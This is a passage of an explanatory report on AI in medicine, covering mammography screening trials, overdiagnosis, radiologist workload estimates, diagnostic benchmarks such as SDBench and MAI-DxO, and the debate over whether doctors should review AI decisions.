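The Malmö radiologists were also unusually well suited to working alone. Fourteen of the sixteen had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years were allowed to read alone. PRAIM did not exclude inexperienced radiologists, but a second radiologist read every image. Neither study shows how well a new radiologist would do as the only reader.

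Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced readers became much less accurate on mammograms when the AI's prediction was wrong. Lång and colleagues argue that automation bias did no harm in MASAI because false positives didn't rise. But a reader who trusts low scores too much will miss cancers, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure. The later figures on interval cancers are more reassuring about that. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still grow with time, and readers may also lose skill.

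The most serious objection is overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, so that treatment harms the patient without any benefit. The risk is greatest for low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. MASAI's AI group had 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the other group. Hernstrom and colleagues reply that about half of the increase was high-grade and that the lowest grade did not increase. The AI group also had more invasive cancers, 270 compared with 217, and most of the additional ones were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of real benefit.

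AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomization should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so 65 of the extra cancers are unexplained. Some may be due to chance. Others may be cancers that double reading would have caught at the next screening, and finding those early could save lives. The rest would be overdiagnosis. If early detection is the main explanation, the next round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

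The rise in sensitivity doesn't rule out overdiagnosis either, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and every overdiagnosed cancer increases it. Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI, because 60% of the extra cancers found in PRAIM (one per 1,000 women) were in situ.

### Radiologists' time and jobs

Zhang reports that about 2.1 million women a year have breast screening in the UK. The table is calculated as if AI saved as many readings per woman there as it did in MASAI. It uses Lång and colleagues' assumption of 50 readings an hour and the 160-hour working month that their estimate implies.

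| | Double reading | With AI | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per woman | 2.07 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Readings per year | 4.36 million | 2.42 million | 1.93 million |
| Hours per year | 87,100 | 48,500 | 38,600 |
| Full-time radiologists | 45 | 25 | 20 |

Even 20 full-time radiologists is probably too high an estimate, because AI mostly removes second readings of low-risk images, which are the quickest to read. At 39 seconds per reading, the figure from PRAIM, the saving would be about 21,000 hours, or the work of 11 full-time radiologists. MASAI didn't measure how long its radiologists took.

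The British health department hopes that AI could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists, according to IET's *NHS launches major trial to test AI in early breast cancer detection*. This is plausible only if it means freeing up part of their time. The work of 20 full-time radiologists equals half a day a week for each of 200 people.

Whether anyone loses a job depends on what hospitals do with those hours. Demand for screening barely responds to the cost of reading in the short run, because health authorities decide whom to invite. With an elasticity near zero, the formula in the first section implies that the number of people needed to read mammograms falls by 44%, the same as the number of readings. But these radiologists can do other work. The New Statesman reports that Fiona Gilbert, one of EDITH's leaders, told the BBC that Britain has a "huge shortfall" of radiologists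 while the number of imaging examinations grows by 8% a year. Authorities could also use the saving to screen more women. Eisemann and colleagues note that recent guidelines recommend extending screening to women in their forties and early seventies.

Jessie Gommers told ecancer that MASAI "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, similarly describes the change as a reorganization of radiologists' work. They are right about the trial, in which AI automated the second reading for 92% of the mammograms in its group and assisted the radiologist who did the first. But a screening programme with enough radiologists could adopt the same procedure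 and hire fewer of them.

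## AI and doctors compared on diagnosis

A radiologist reading a mammogram already has the image and one main question to answer about it, but a doctor with an undiagnosed patient also has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when she knows enough to stop. Most medical AI doesn't make these decisions. It typically examines all of a patient's symptoms, lab results and scans at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

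Microsoft researchers built a test that includes these decisions. They also built an AI system that did far better on the test than generalist doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described early versions of both, and *Science* published the final study on 22 October 2026.

### A case that starts with a few sentences

SDBench tests diagnosis using 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which selects cases that are difficult and instructive. A doctor or an AI first gets a summary of two or three sentences. For example, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The doctor or AI can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

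A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and answers the solver's requests. It gives only what the solver asks for and rejects vague orders such as "blood work". If the solver orders a test that isn't in the published case, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it replied that the result was unavailable, but this hinted to solvers that they were on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

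A second model, the Judge, compares the solver's answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would be largely the same. To check the Judge, doctors marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with it on five, mostly because they thought it too strict. The test also adds up costs, at $300 per visit plus the price of each medical test at a large American health system.

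### One model playing five doctors

The Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, is not a new model trained for medicine. It makes an existing language model play a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
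- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would be just as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests, or gives its diagnosis if it is confident enough. In one version, it receives the estimated price of each test and can cancel the order.

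Dr. Challenger's role addresses a known weakness of language models. In another 2026 study, published in JAMA Network Open and described by M3 Global Research, the models settled on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, describes a case in which the panel helped. The patient had weak legs, frequent falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, concentrated on nerve disease and never found the cause. The panel noticed that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, suspected scurvy, and confirmed it by measuring vitamin C.

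### How much the panel adds

Generalist doctors working without references correctly diagnosed 22% of the journal's cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The table instead compares the AI with generalists who could use textbooks and online references. The costs and the AI's exact scores come from ifeng.

| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
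|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with the MAI-DxO panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| The same, with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

GPT-5 alone accounts for about nine-tenths of the accuracy gap between the doctors and MAI-DxO. The panel adds only four percentage points, but it cuts the cost of the diagnosis by about a third. The AI can beat the doctors without spending more on tests. Unaided GPT-5 spent much more than the doctors, but MAI-DxO with a budget spent less than half as much as the doctors and was still more than twice as accurate.

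The panel helped weaker models more. In the 2025 version of the study, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. It raised the accuracy of o3, then the best of these models, only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which could have been chance. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel's gains were also limited on emergency cases. So a hospital could get most of this diagnostic ability cheaply from a general-purpose model. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running o3 at about $0.15 per case.

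The final study also included 325 cases from emergency departments, which were more typical than the journal's puzzles. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of these correctly and the doctors 47%. The doctors did better than they had on the puzzles, but the AI still led, so its advantage isn't confined to rare diseases that a generalist might never see.

### Second opinions in an emergency department

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors. The model saw only the records of 79 real patients, randomly selected from the hospital's emergency department. It and the doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing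 who had written them, and for more than 80% of the lists they said they couldn't tell whether the author was human.

The table shows how many of the 79 lists included the right diagnosis or one very close to it, calculated from the percentages in the study.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 52 (66%) | 43 (54%) | 38 (48%) |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 55 (70%) | 48 (61%) | 40 (51%) |
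| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 63 (80%) | 60 (76%) | 54 (68%) |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived and their records contained the least information. By admission, it was only three patients ahead of the better doctor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two doctors are too few to represent the profession, and these two differed from each other about as much as the better one differed from the model.

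The study is known for its results with o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, which the researchers tested on written cases in five other experiments. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary references in an earlier study. It also explained its reasoning more thoroughly. But Brodeur and colleagues go too far in claiming "superhuman performance in every experiment". On six diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97% and doctors 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous conditions they must not miss, arguably the most important skill in an emergency. When Science published the study in 2026, the title no longer included "superhuman".

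### Treatment over several visits

After diagnosing a patient, a doctor often has to choose a treatment, see whether it works and adjust it. Google built a version of its medical chatbot, AMIE, for this work. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 21 primary care doctors in Canada and India. Nature published the study in June 2026.

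One part of AMIE chats with the patient, while the other searches 627 clinical guidelines, drafts four treatment plans and merges them into one within about a minute. Trained actors played patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits by text chat. They went through every scenario once with AMIE and once with a doctor, who could consult the same guidelines. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which were AMIE's.

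The specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall after the first visit, compared with 74% of the doctors' plans. After the later visits, there was no significant difference. At every visit, the specialists found at least 90% of AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough, compared with 70% or less of the doctors'. When specialists and actors compared the two on other qualities, such as explaining the options, they typically saw no difference in half of the cases, preferred AMIE in 42% and preferred the doctor in 8%.

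Some of this advantage may come from how the study was designed. The doctors had to type out their plans, so a vague plan could mean the doctor didn't know the dose or didn't bother to write it. The researchers also built the scenarios around guidelines and gave credit for following and citing them, which suits a system that can read hundreds of pages in a minute. Following guidelines is a large part of good care, but doctors sometimes have good reasons to depart from them.

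An AI can outperform doctors and still be unreliable. In a separate quiz on medicines, AMIE answered 74% of the easier questions correctly and the doctors 67%, even with drug reference material available.

### What the comparisons leave out

The doctors in the Microsoft study were generalists working alone. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, cites TechCrunch's objection that in real hospitals specialists or teams handle such difficult cases. The test cannot show that AI is better than those teams, because it takes the diagnosis in each published report as the correct answer, so every case had already been solved by somebody. Hospital teams may still fail on other cases, since journals are unlikely to publish cases that nobody solved.

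Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master such a range of cases, and they ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. The right comparison depends on what the AI would replace. For a patient at a remote clinic, the alternative may well be one generalist, and the study suggests that AI could help a great deal there. The study provides much less evidence on whether a large hospital could do without its specialists. According to ifeng, Microsoft aims to surpass the strongest clinical teams, and it will need to compare its AI with those teams to show that it has.

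Another limit is that skilled people had already done much of the work. A solver who asks about the patient's throat gets a finding in clinical language because a doctor examined the throat, recognized what she saw and wrote it down. The opening summary also draws on doctors' findings. One summary, of a man in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure, includes a hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) of 56.9%, which a patient could not supply. In the Boston study, o1 worked from notes that the hospital's staff had written. AMIE had to get its information by talking to actors, some of whom withheld part of the truth, but the actors' scripts contained everything needed for the right answer.

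SDBench's journal cases also include no healthy people and nobody with a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. A family doctor sees many people who would get better without treatment, and part of her skill is to leave them untreated. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice. But they come from hospital records that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench* as resembling discharge summaries, so these patients were probably ill enough to be in hospital.

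None of the three studies measured whether patients did better. A more accurate diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment in time. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors often face more urgent decisions than the exact diagnosis, such as which patients to see first and which to admit. They also tested the model by itself, so their results don't show whether a doctor using it would do better than either alone.

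The models in these studies are also old. Google built AMIE's chat component on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and OpenAI released o1 in 2024. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores probably understate what AI could do on the same tests today. But higher scores would not remove the studies' other limits.

### Limits that later studies have removed

Comparing AI with a panel of doctors from several specialties is a stronger test than comparing it with lone generalists. China Science Daily's *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (2026) reports on such a test of MIRA, a system from Heidelberg University Hospital that Nature published on the same day as AMIE. MIRA worked through more than 500 real emergency cases by questioning an AI that played the patient and choosing from over 85,000 options for tests, prescriptions, operations and admissions. It diagnosed 87.8% of the cases correctly,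 compared with 78.1% for the panel of six doctors.

The AI still scored higher than the doctors, but by 10 points instead of MAI-DxO's 33 on emergency cases. The two studies used different cases, so the doctors may not be the reason the margins differ. Still, the difference suggests that how superhuman an AI looks depends heavily on which doctors it is compared with.

In October, Schaekermann announced a study in which Google tested AMIE on real patients (*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). At Beth Israel Deaconess, 98 people described their symptoms to AMIE before seeing a doctor. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but they stepped in to correct or add something in up to six chats. The study had no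 comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without chatting to AMIE first.

With real patients in a clinic, doctors wrote better treatment plans than AMIE, according to *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026). AMIE's plans had been as good as doctors' in the test with actors, so that test was not enough to predict how AMIE would do in a clinic. This may be because real patients fit the guidelines less neatly than scenarios written around them.

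MAI-DxO faces a similar test at the same hospital. 박 reported in October 2026 that the study had begun, but EconoTimes described it as planned and gave no start date. Patients will interact with the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. According to ifeng, the researchers also want to know whether it can help decide which emergency patients need care first. The study should show whether MAI-DxO can get the facts it needs from sick people instead of from a Gatekeeper with a complete file. But if the doctors treat patients according to their own assessments, it won't show whether following the AI's advice would have made anyone healthier.

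## Whether a doctor's judgement improves on the AI's

Most of the studies in the previous section compared an AI with doctors who weren't using it, but hospitals generally plan to give doctors the AI's answer and let them correct its mistakes. "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?", an essay published in the medical journal JAMA on 17 August 2026, argues that it probably will, because as AI improves, doctors' corrections will make care worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House adviser and a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, Khosla's son Neal and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the university. Vinay Prasad, a doctor, wrote that he hadn't seen doctors so angry since people began calling them providers, but he found the essay's claim "absolutely possible".

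### The case against a human in the loop

According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors named five tasks at which they think large language models already surpass doctors:

- gathering information from patients
- diagnosing conditions
- choosing tests within a budget
- recommending treatments
- managing some chronic diseases, such as diabetes and high cholesterol

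A forecast quoted by Owens (2026) in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* excludes surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures, which current robots can't perform by themselves. For other tasks, it predicts that autonomous AI will "likely be ready" in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". This is more careful than Hinton's advice about radiologists because it concerns tasks rather than jobs, and readiness rather than use. It is also hard to refute, because a single narrow workflow would count as "some".

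Much of their evidence resembles the studies in the previous section, including Microsoft's. In another study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. One of the few trials with real patients tested a voice-based AI that adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients using it reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care, but adjusting one drug is a much narrower job than looking after a patient.

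The more controversial claim is that "as AI improves, having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care". In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who overrules it would usually replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor reviews 1,000 of the AI's answers, corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers.

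| AI's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 25 | 48 | 92.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 50 | 95.0% |

Her review helps until the AI's accuracy passes about 91%, and after that patients would do better with the AI working alone. They still do better each time the AI improves, even with her review. She would probably overrule the AI less often once she learned how accurate it was, but for her review to help at 99.9% accuracy, she would have to wrongly change fewer than one correct answer in 2,000. The calculation counts all errors equally, though one correction that saves a life could outweigh many harmless changes.

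Several parties to this dispute have money or work at stake. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, a virtual clinic that Neal Khosla runs. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a partner in a firm that invests in healthcare companies. The American Medical Association (AMA), which insists on keeping doctors in the loop, represents the people whose work AI might take.

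### Good advice that doctors ignore

The best-known test of whether a doctor's judgement improves on the AI's is a randomized trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published in 2024. They gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of the doctors could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual references. They scored the doctors' reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

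The doctors had access to GPT-4, which diagnosed better than they did, but gained almost nothing from it. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, attributes this partly to human bias (*Jonathan Chen on AI in Medicine*, The Future of Medicine). He has also said that many of the doctors asked GPT-4 narrow questions, as they would a search engine, instead of pasting in the whole case. Training could fix that second problem fairly easily, so the result may apply more to doctors new to chatbots than to doctors in general.

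A second trial by Goh's group fits the essay less well. In it, 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without. Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* gives the scores as 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-4 alone, so the doctors made the AI's score neither measurably better nor worse. OpenAI's o1-preview later scored 86% by itself on such cases. Neither trial shows whether doctors using o1-preview would have risen to 86% or stayed far below it.

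Radiologists have also failed to benefit from a more accurate AI. In a 2023 experiment, the MIT economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, and sometimes the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two readings as independent, although both came from the same image. A shadow that resembles pneumonia can affect both readings, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

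Radiologists did better with the AI's estimates when those were confident, and worse when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital should usually assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom have a radiologist read it with the AI's help. This would avoid the problem Emanuel describes, because nobody would be correcting the AI. Radiologists would still have work, and their accuracy improved when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

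A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that doctors working with AI did not outperform AI alone.

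These results support the essay, but they are averages over very different tasks and arrangements. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them used anything like current language models. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. A hospital where doctors now work unaided would probably do better by giving them AI, even if that isn't the best possible arrangement.

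Emanuel and his co-authors also cite chess, but its history supports their argument less than it seems to. By their account, an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and AI alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers by 2017. So people may have had something to add for as long as twelve years after they could no longer win by themselves. Under the essay's rule, there should have been no such period, though the equivalent in medicine could be much shorter given how fast AI is improving.

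### Bad advice that doctors accept

Doctors also make the opposite mistake of trusting an AI that is wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to assess cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on did little to help.

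In a 2026 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the AI. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead, citing a test result that wasn't in the file. Doctors who could see the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, and the others 84.9%. Since every doctor took the course, the trial doesn't show how much worse they would have done without it.

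These studies give critics of the essay little support, because they show doctors failing at the job a human in the loop is supposed to do. But they don't support autonomous AI either. Without review, every planted error in Qazi's trial would have gone uncorrected. Half of the suggestions in the flawed group contained errors, which is far more than a hospital should tolerate. At a realistic error rate, doctors would see fewer bad suggestions but would probably also become less watchful.

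A common remedy is for the doctor to decide first. Dhruv Khullar, a doctor interviewed in Tradeoffs' *Should I trust AI to diagnose me* (2025), consults AI only after reaching his own diagnosis, to check whether he has missed anything. This avoids anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one hears. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft compared the two orders in a trial with 70 American doctors, also described by Bihorac. The doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, but the difference was not significant.

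The trial also suggested that the AI can anchor on the doctor's opinion. Its answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them beforehand, but in 3% when it answered first. A doctor who includes her own theory when she asks for a second opinion may have it repeated back to her. This finding came from an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, so it needs to be replicated.

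In another experiment, 48 doctors listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Here too, recording their own judgement before seeing the AI's did not make them more accurate overall. Bihorac proposes that hospitals give the same case to the doctor and the AI, let each record an impression before seeing the other's, and then look at what happens when they disagree. This would make the two opinions more independent, but somebody would still have to decide which one is right.

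### Information from real patients

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, replied to the essay in a post called "On Straw Men and Doormen". He accepted that AI will often beat doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way. But he objected that patients don't supply curated facts. They usually don't know which parts of their story matter, so a doctor has to draw those parts out.

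His evidence was an Oxford study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in 2026. About 1,300 members of the public read a medical scenario and had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their normal methods at home, such as a search engine. Some left out important details when describing the scenario to the chatbot, and some overlooked a correct suggestion among several wrong ones.

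*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who call this "just a bad study". They point out that the participants weren't ill. In one scenario the patient had the worst headache of her life, but a participant told the chatbot only that the headache was bad. They argue that someone who really had that headache would have said it was the worst of her life.

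Critics of the Oxford study are right that acting out someone else's symptoms is artificial, but the evidence they favour also relies on actors. In 159 simulated consultations, specialists rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors, who had to work by text chat, which few of them were used to. The Oxford participants also used older, general-purpose chatbots that mostly responded to questions, while Google designed AMIE to take a medical history. The two results are compatible if a chatbot has to be designed to ask patients about their symptoms. In that case, the Oxford study is a good reason not to expect much from giving patients an ordinary chatbot, but it is a poor guide to what a purpose-built system can do.

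The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the essay's studies weren't based on real-world medicine, so its argument "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that there are too few real-world studies, and says that liability and payment rules make them hard to do. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* adds that medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement are a reason for caution.

The best answer to both Wachter and Topol is a 2025 study of 461 real visits to an online urgent care service. Daniel Zeltzer and colleagues compared the treatment an AI recommended, after it chatted with the patient, with what the doctor finally recommended. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the doctors' in 67%. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' to be potentially harmful.

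Emanuel and Baker-Butler present this as evidence against keeping a human in the loop, since the doctors had access to the AI's advice. But the researchers didn't know whether the doctors had looked at it, so the study can't show that reviewing the AI's advice made care worse. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health, the company that makes it, paid for the study. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the patients' complaints were simple, mostly respiratory or urinary. Even so, the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low.

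It is useful for an AI to leave a case undecided when its confidence is low. Doctors could then take those cases, an arrangement similar to the one Agarwal and colleagues favour. This depends on the AI's confidence being low in the cases it would probably get wrong. Wachter expects AI to learn to make sense of messy cases, so for him this argument for the doctor is temporary. His more lasting disagreement with Emanuel is about the rest of a doctor's work.

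### The doorman and the doctor who answers for the decision

Wachter thinks hospitals could make the same mistake with doctors as a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door, then finds out too late that he also hailed taxis, recognized regular guests and kept an eye on the street. Chida (2026), in *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, gives a good example from when she was a medical student. A woman came in with abdominal pain, and Chida correctly suspected irritable bowel syndrome. A study of diagnostic accuracy would have given her full marks, but she had missed that the patient was worried. Her supervisor noticed the patient looking at the floor and asked what was worrying her. The patient's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. They talked for fifteen minutes, and the patient left visibly relieved.

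Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doormen don't kill people. They cite estimates that American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and they compare keeping a doctor in the loop to having a person drive a car with safety features when a driverless taxi would be safer. They have a fair point that patients might be giving up safety for the sake of being noticed. But the number of mistakes doctors make doesn't show how many an autonomous AI would make with the same patients. Emanuel also told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose people, and that the comparison needs better data.

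The AMA responded with a different argument. Two days after the essay appeared, Owens reported on a framework that the association had written with the Digital Medicine Society. It sets out five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians, the first of which, according to the AMA, is to preserve trust through human connection. Others include clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology. The association concedes in the framework that its objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2026).

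John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine. These arguments are about what medicine is and what patients want, and they don't contradict the claim that a doctor's corrections make an accurate AI less accurate. The Digital Medicine Society (2026) held a workshop in May partly to inform a "scope of practice framework" (scope of practice means the rules on who may do which medical work).

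Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman made the most careful version of this argument in Annals of Internal Medicine in October. Both had worked on Goh's 2024 trial, so they knew how well AI could diagnose without a doctor. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that treatment decisions have no single correct answer. They depend on which risks the patient should accept, and trials often leave out people with several illnesses or unusual goals. A doctor may have good reason to depart from the guidelines, and then "someone must answer for that deviation".

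Part of this is still a question of accuracy, because an AI can also ask a patient what she wants, and a study could measure whether its plans suit patients as well as a doctor's do. Such a study couldn't change the fact that a doctor has a stake in the result and an AI doesn't. Parsons and Rodman think people who will answer for a decision weigh it differently. A company could take on the legal liability, as the maker of the eye-screening software has done, but it wouldn't see the patient at the next appointment.

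They add that accountability is real only if the doctor "still reasons about the decision", which rules out a doctor who merely signs what the AI produces. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter relays a question from the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello that raises the same problem from the doctor's side. If the AI has been right the last 20 times and then fails, is it fair for the patient to sue the doctor who had learned to trust it?

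Emanuel's argument remains a problem for Parsons and Rodman, because a doctor who really reasons about each decision will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. They could reply that patients should accept some loss of accuracy so that someone is responsible for their care. Many patients might agree if the loss is small, but if it is large, the doctor would have to explain to them why their care is worse than it could be.

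### How much paid work each argument supports

The argument from accuracy supports a doctor's work only in cases where she does better than the AI. At the online clinic, those might eventually be the 21% in which the AI made no recommendation, which are probably the harder ones. Most medicine is less simple than the clinic's work. According to *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States. That share is likely to rise as AI improves, so a doctor starting a 40-year career has reason not to rely on this argument alone.

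Physical procedures are a much better basis for employment in the near term, because patients need operations and no machine can do them alone. Better diagnosis might even lead to more operations. The need for procedures protects surgeons far more than family doctors, and only until robots improve.

The arguments about connection and responsibility can hold however accurate the AI becomes, but they imply very different amounts of a doctor's time. The table assumes that a visit now takes a doctor 20 minutes and that AI takes over everything the doctor isn't needed for. The last column uses the formula from the first section with an elasticity of demand of 0.5.

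| What the doctor still does | Minutes per visit | Jobs if visits stay the same | Jobs at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with the patient at length | 15 | −25% | −13% |
| Weighs the decision and answers for it | 5 | −75% | −50% |
| Signs the AI's plan | 1 | −95% | −78% |

The minutes are invented, but the order is plausible. Accountability as Parsons and Rodman describe it takes several times as much work as a signature. Even so, there would be many fewer doctors than there are now unless cheaper visits brought in many more patients.

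Long conversations would provide the most work, though not necessarily for doctors. A nurse or counsellor, who would cost less, could also have noticed that the woman in the clinic was frightened. If comfort were the main task left to people, pay would probably fall, as it did for the inventory clerks Autor and Thompson describe. Current evidence supports Khullar's view that a doctor must be more than an empathic human, but his reason is that AI still makes mistakes.

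Patients may also want less human contact than doctors assume. John Lantos writes that his doctors gave him excellent high-tech treatment, but that chatbots were better at helping him understand what was happening. He expects doctors to become the technicians of medicine while AI does the explaining. In KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026), Wachter calls AI the first technology he has seen that essentially feels like talking with a human. A preference for a human doctor doesn't depend on accuracy, but it can change, and insurers would have to be willing to pay for the doctor.

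## AI in ordinary consultations: notes, error checks and repeat prescriptions

Clinics already use AI with large numbers of real patients, though mostly for narrower work than the diagnoses in the last two sections. When AI drafts a doctor's notes, it takes over little besides the typing. In Nairobi, clinicians make their own decisions and software checks those decisions for mistakes. Utah plans to let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

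### Drafting the note

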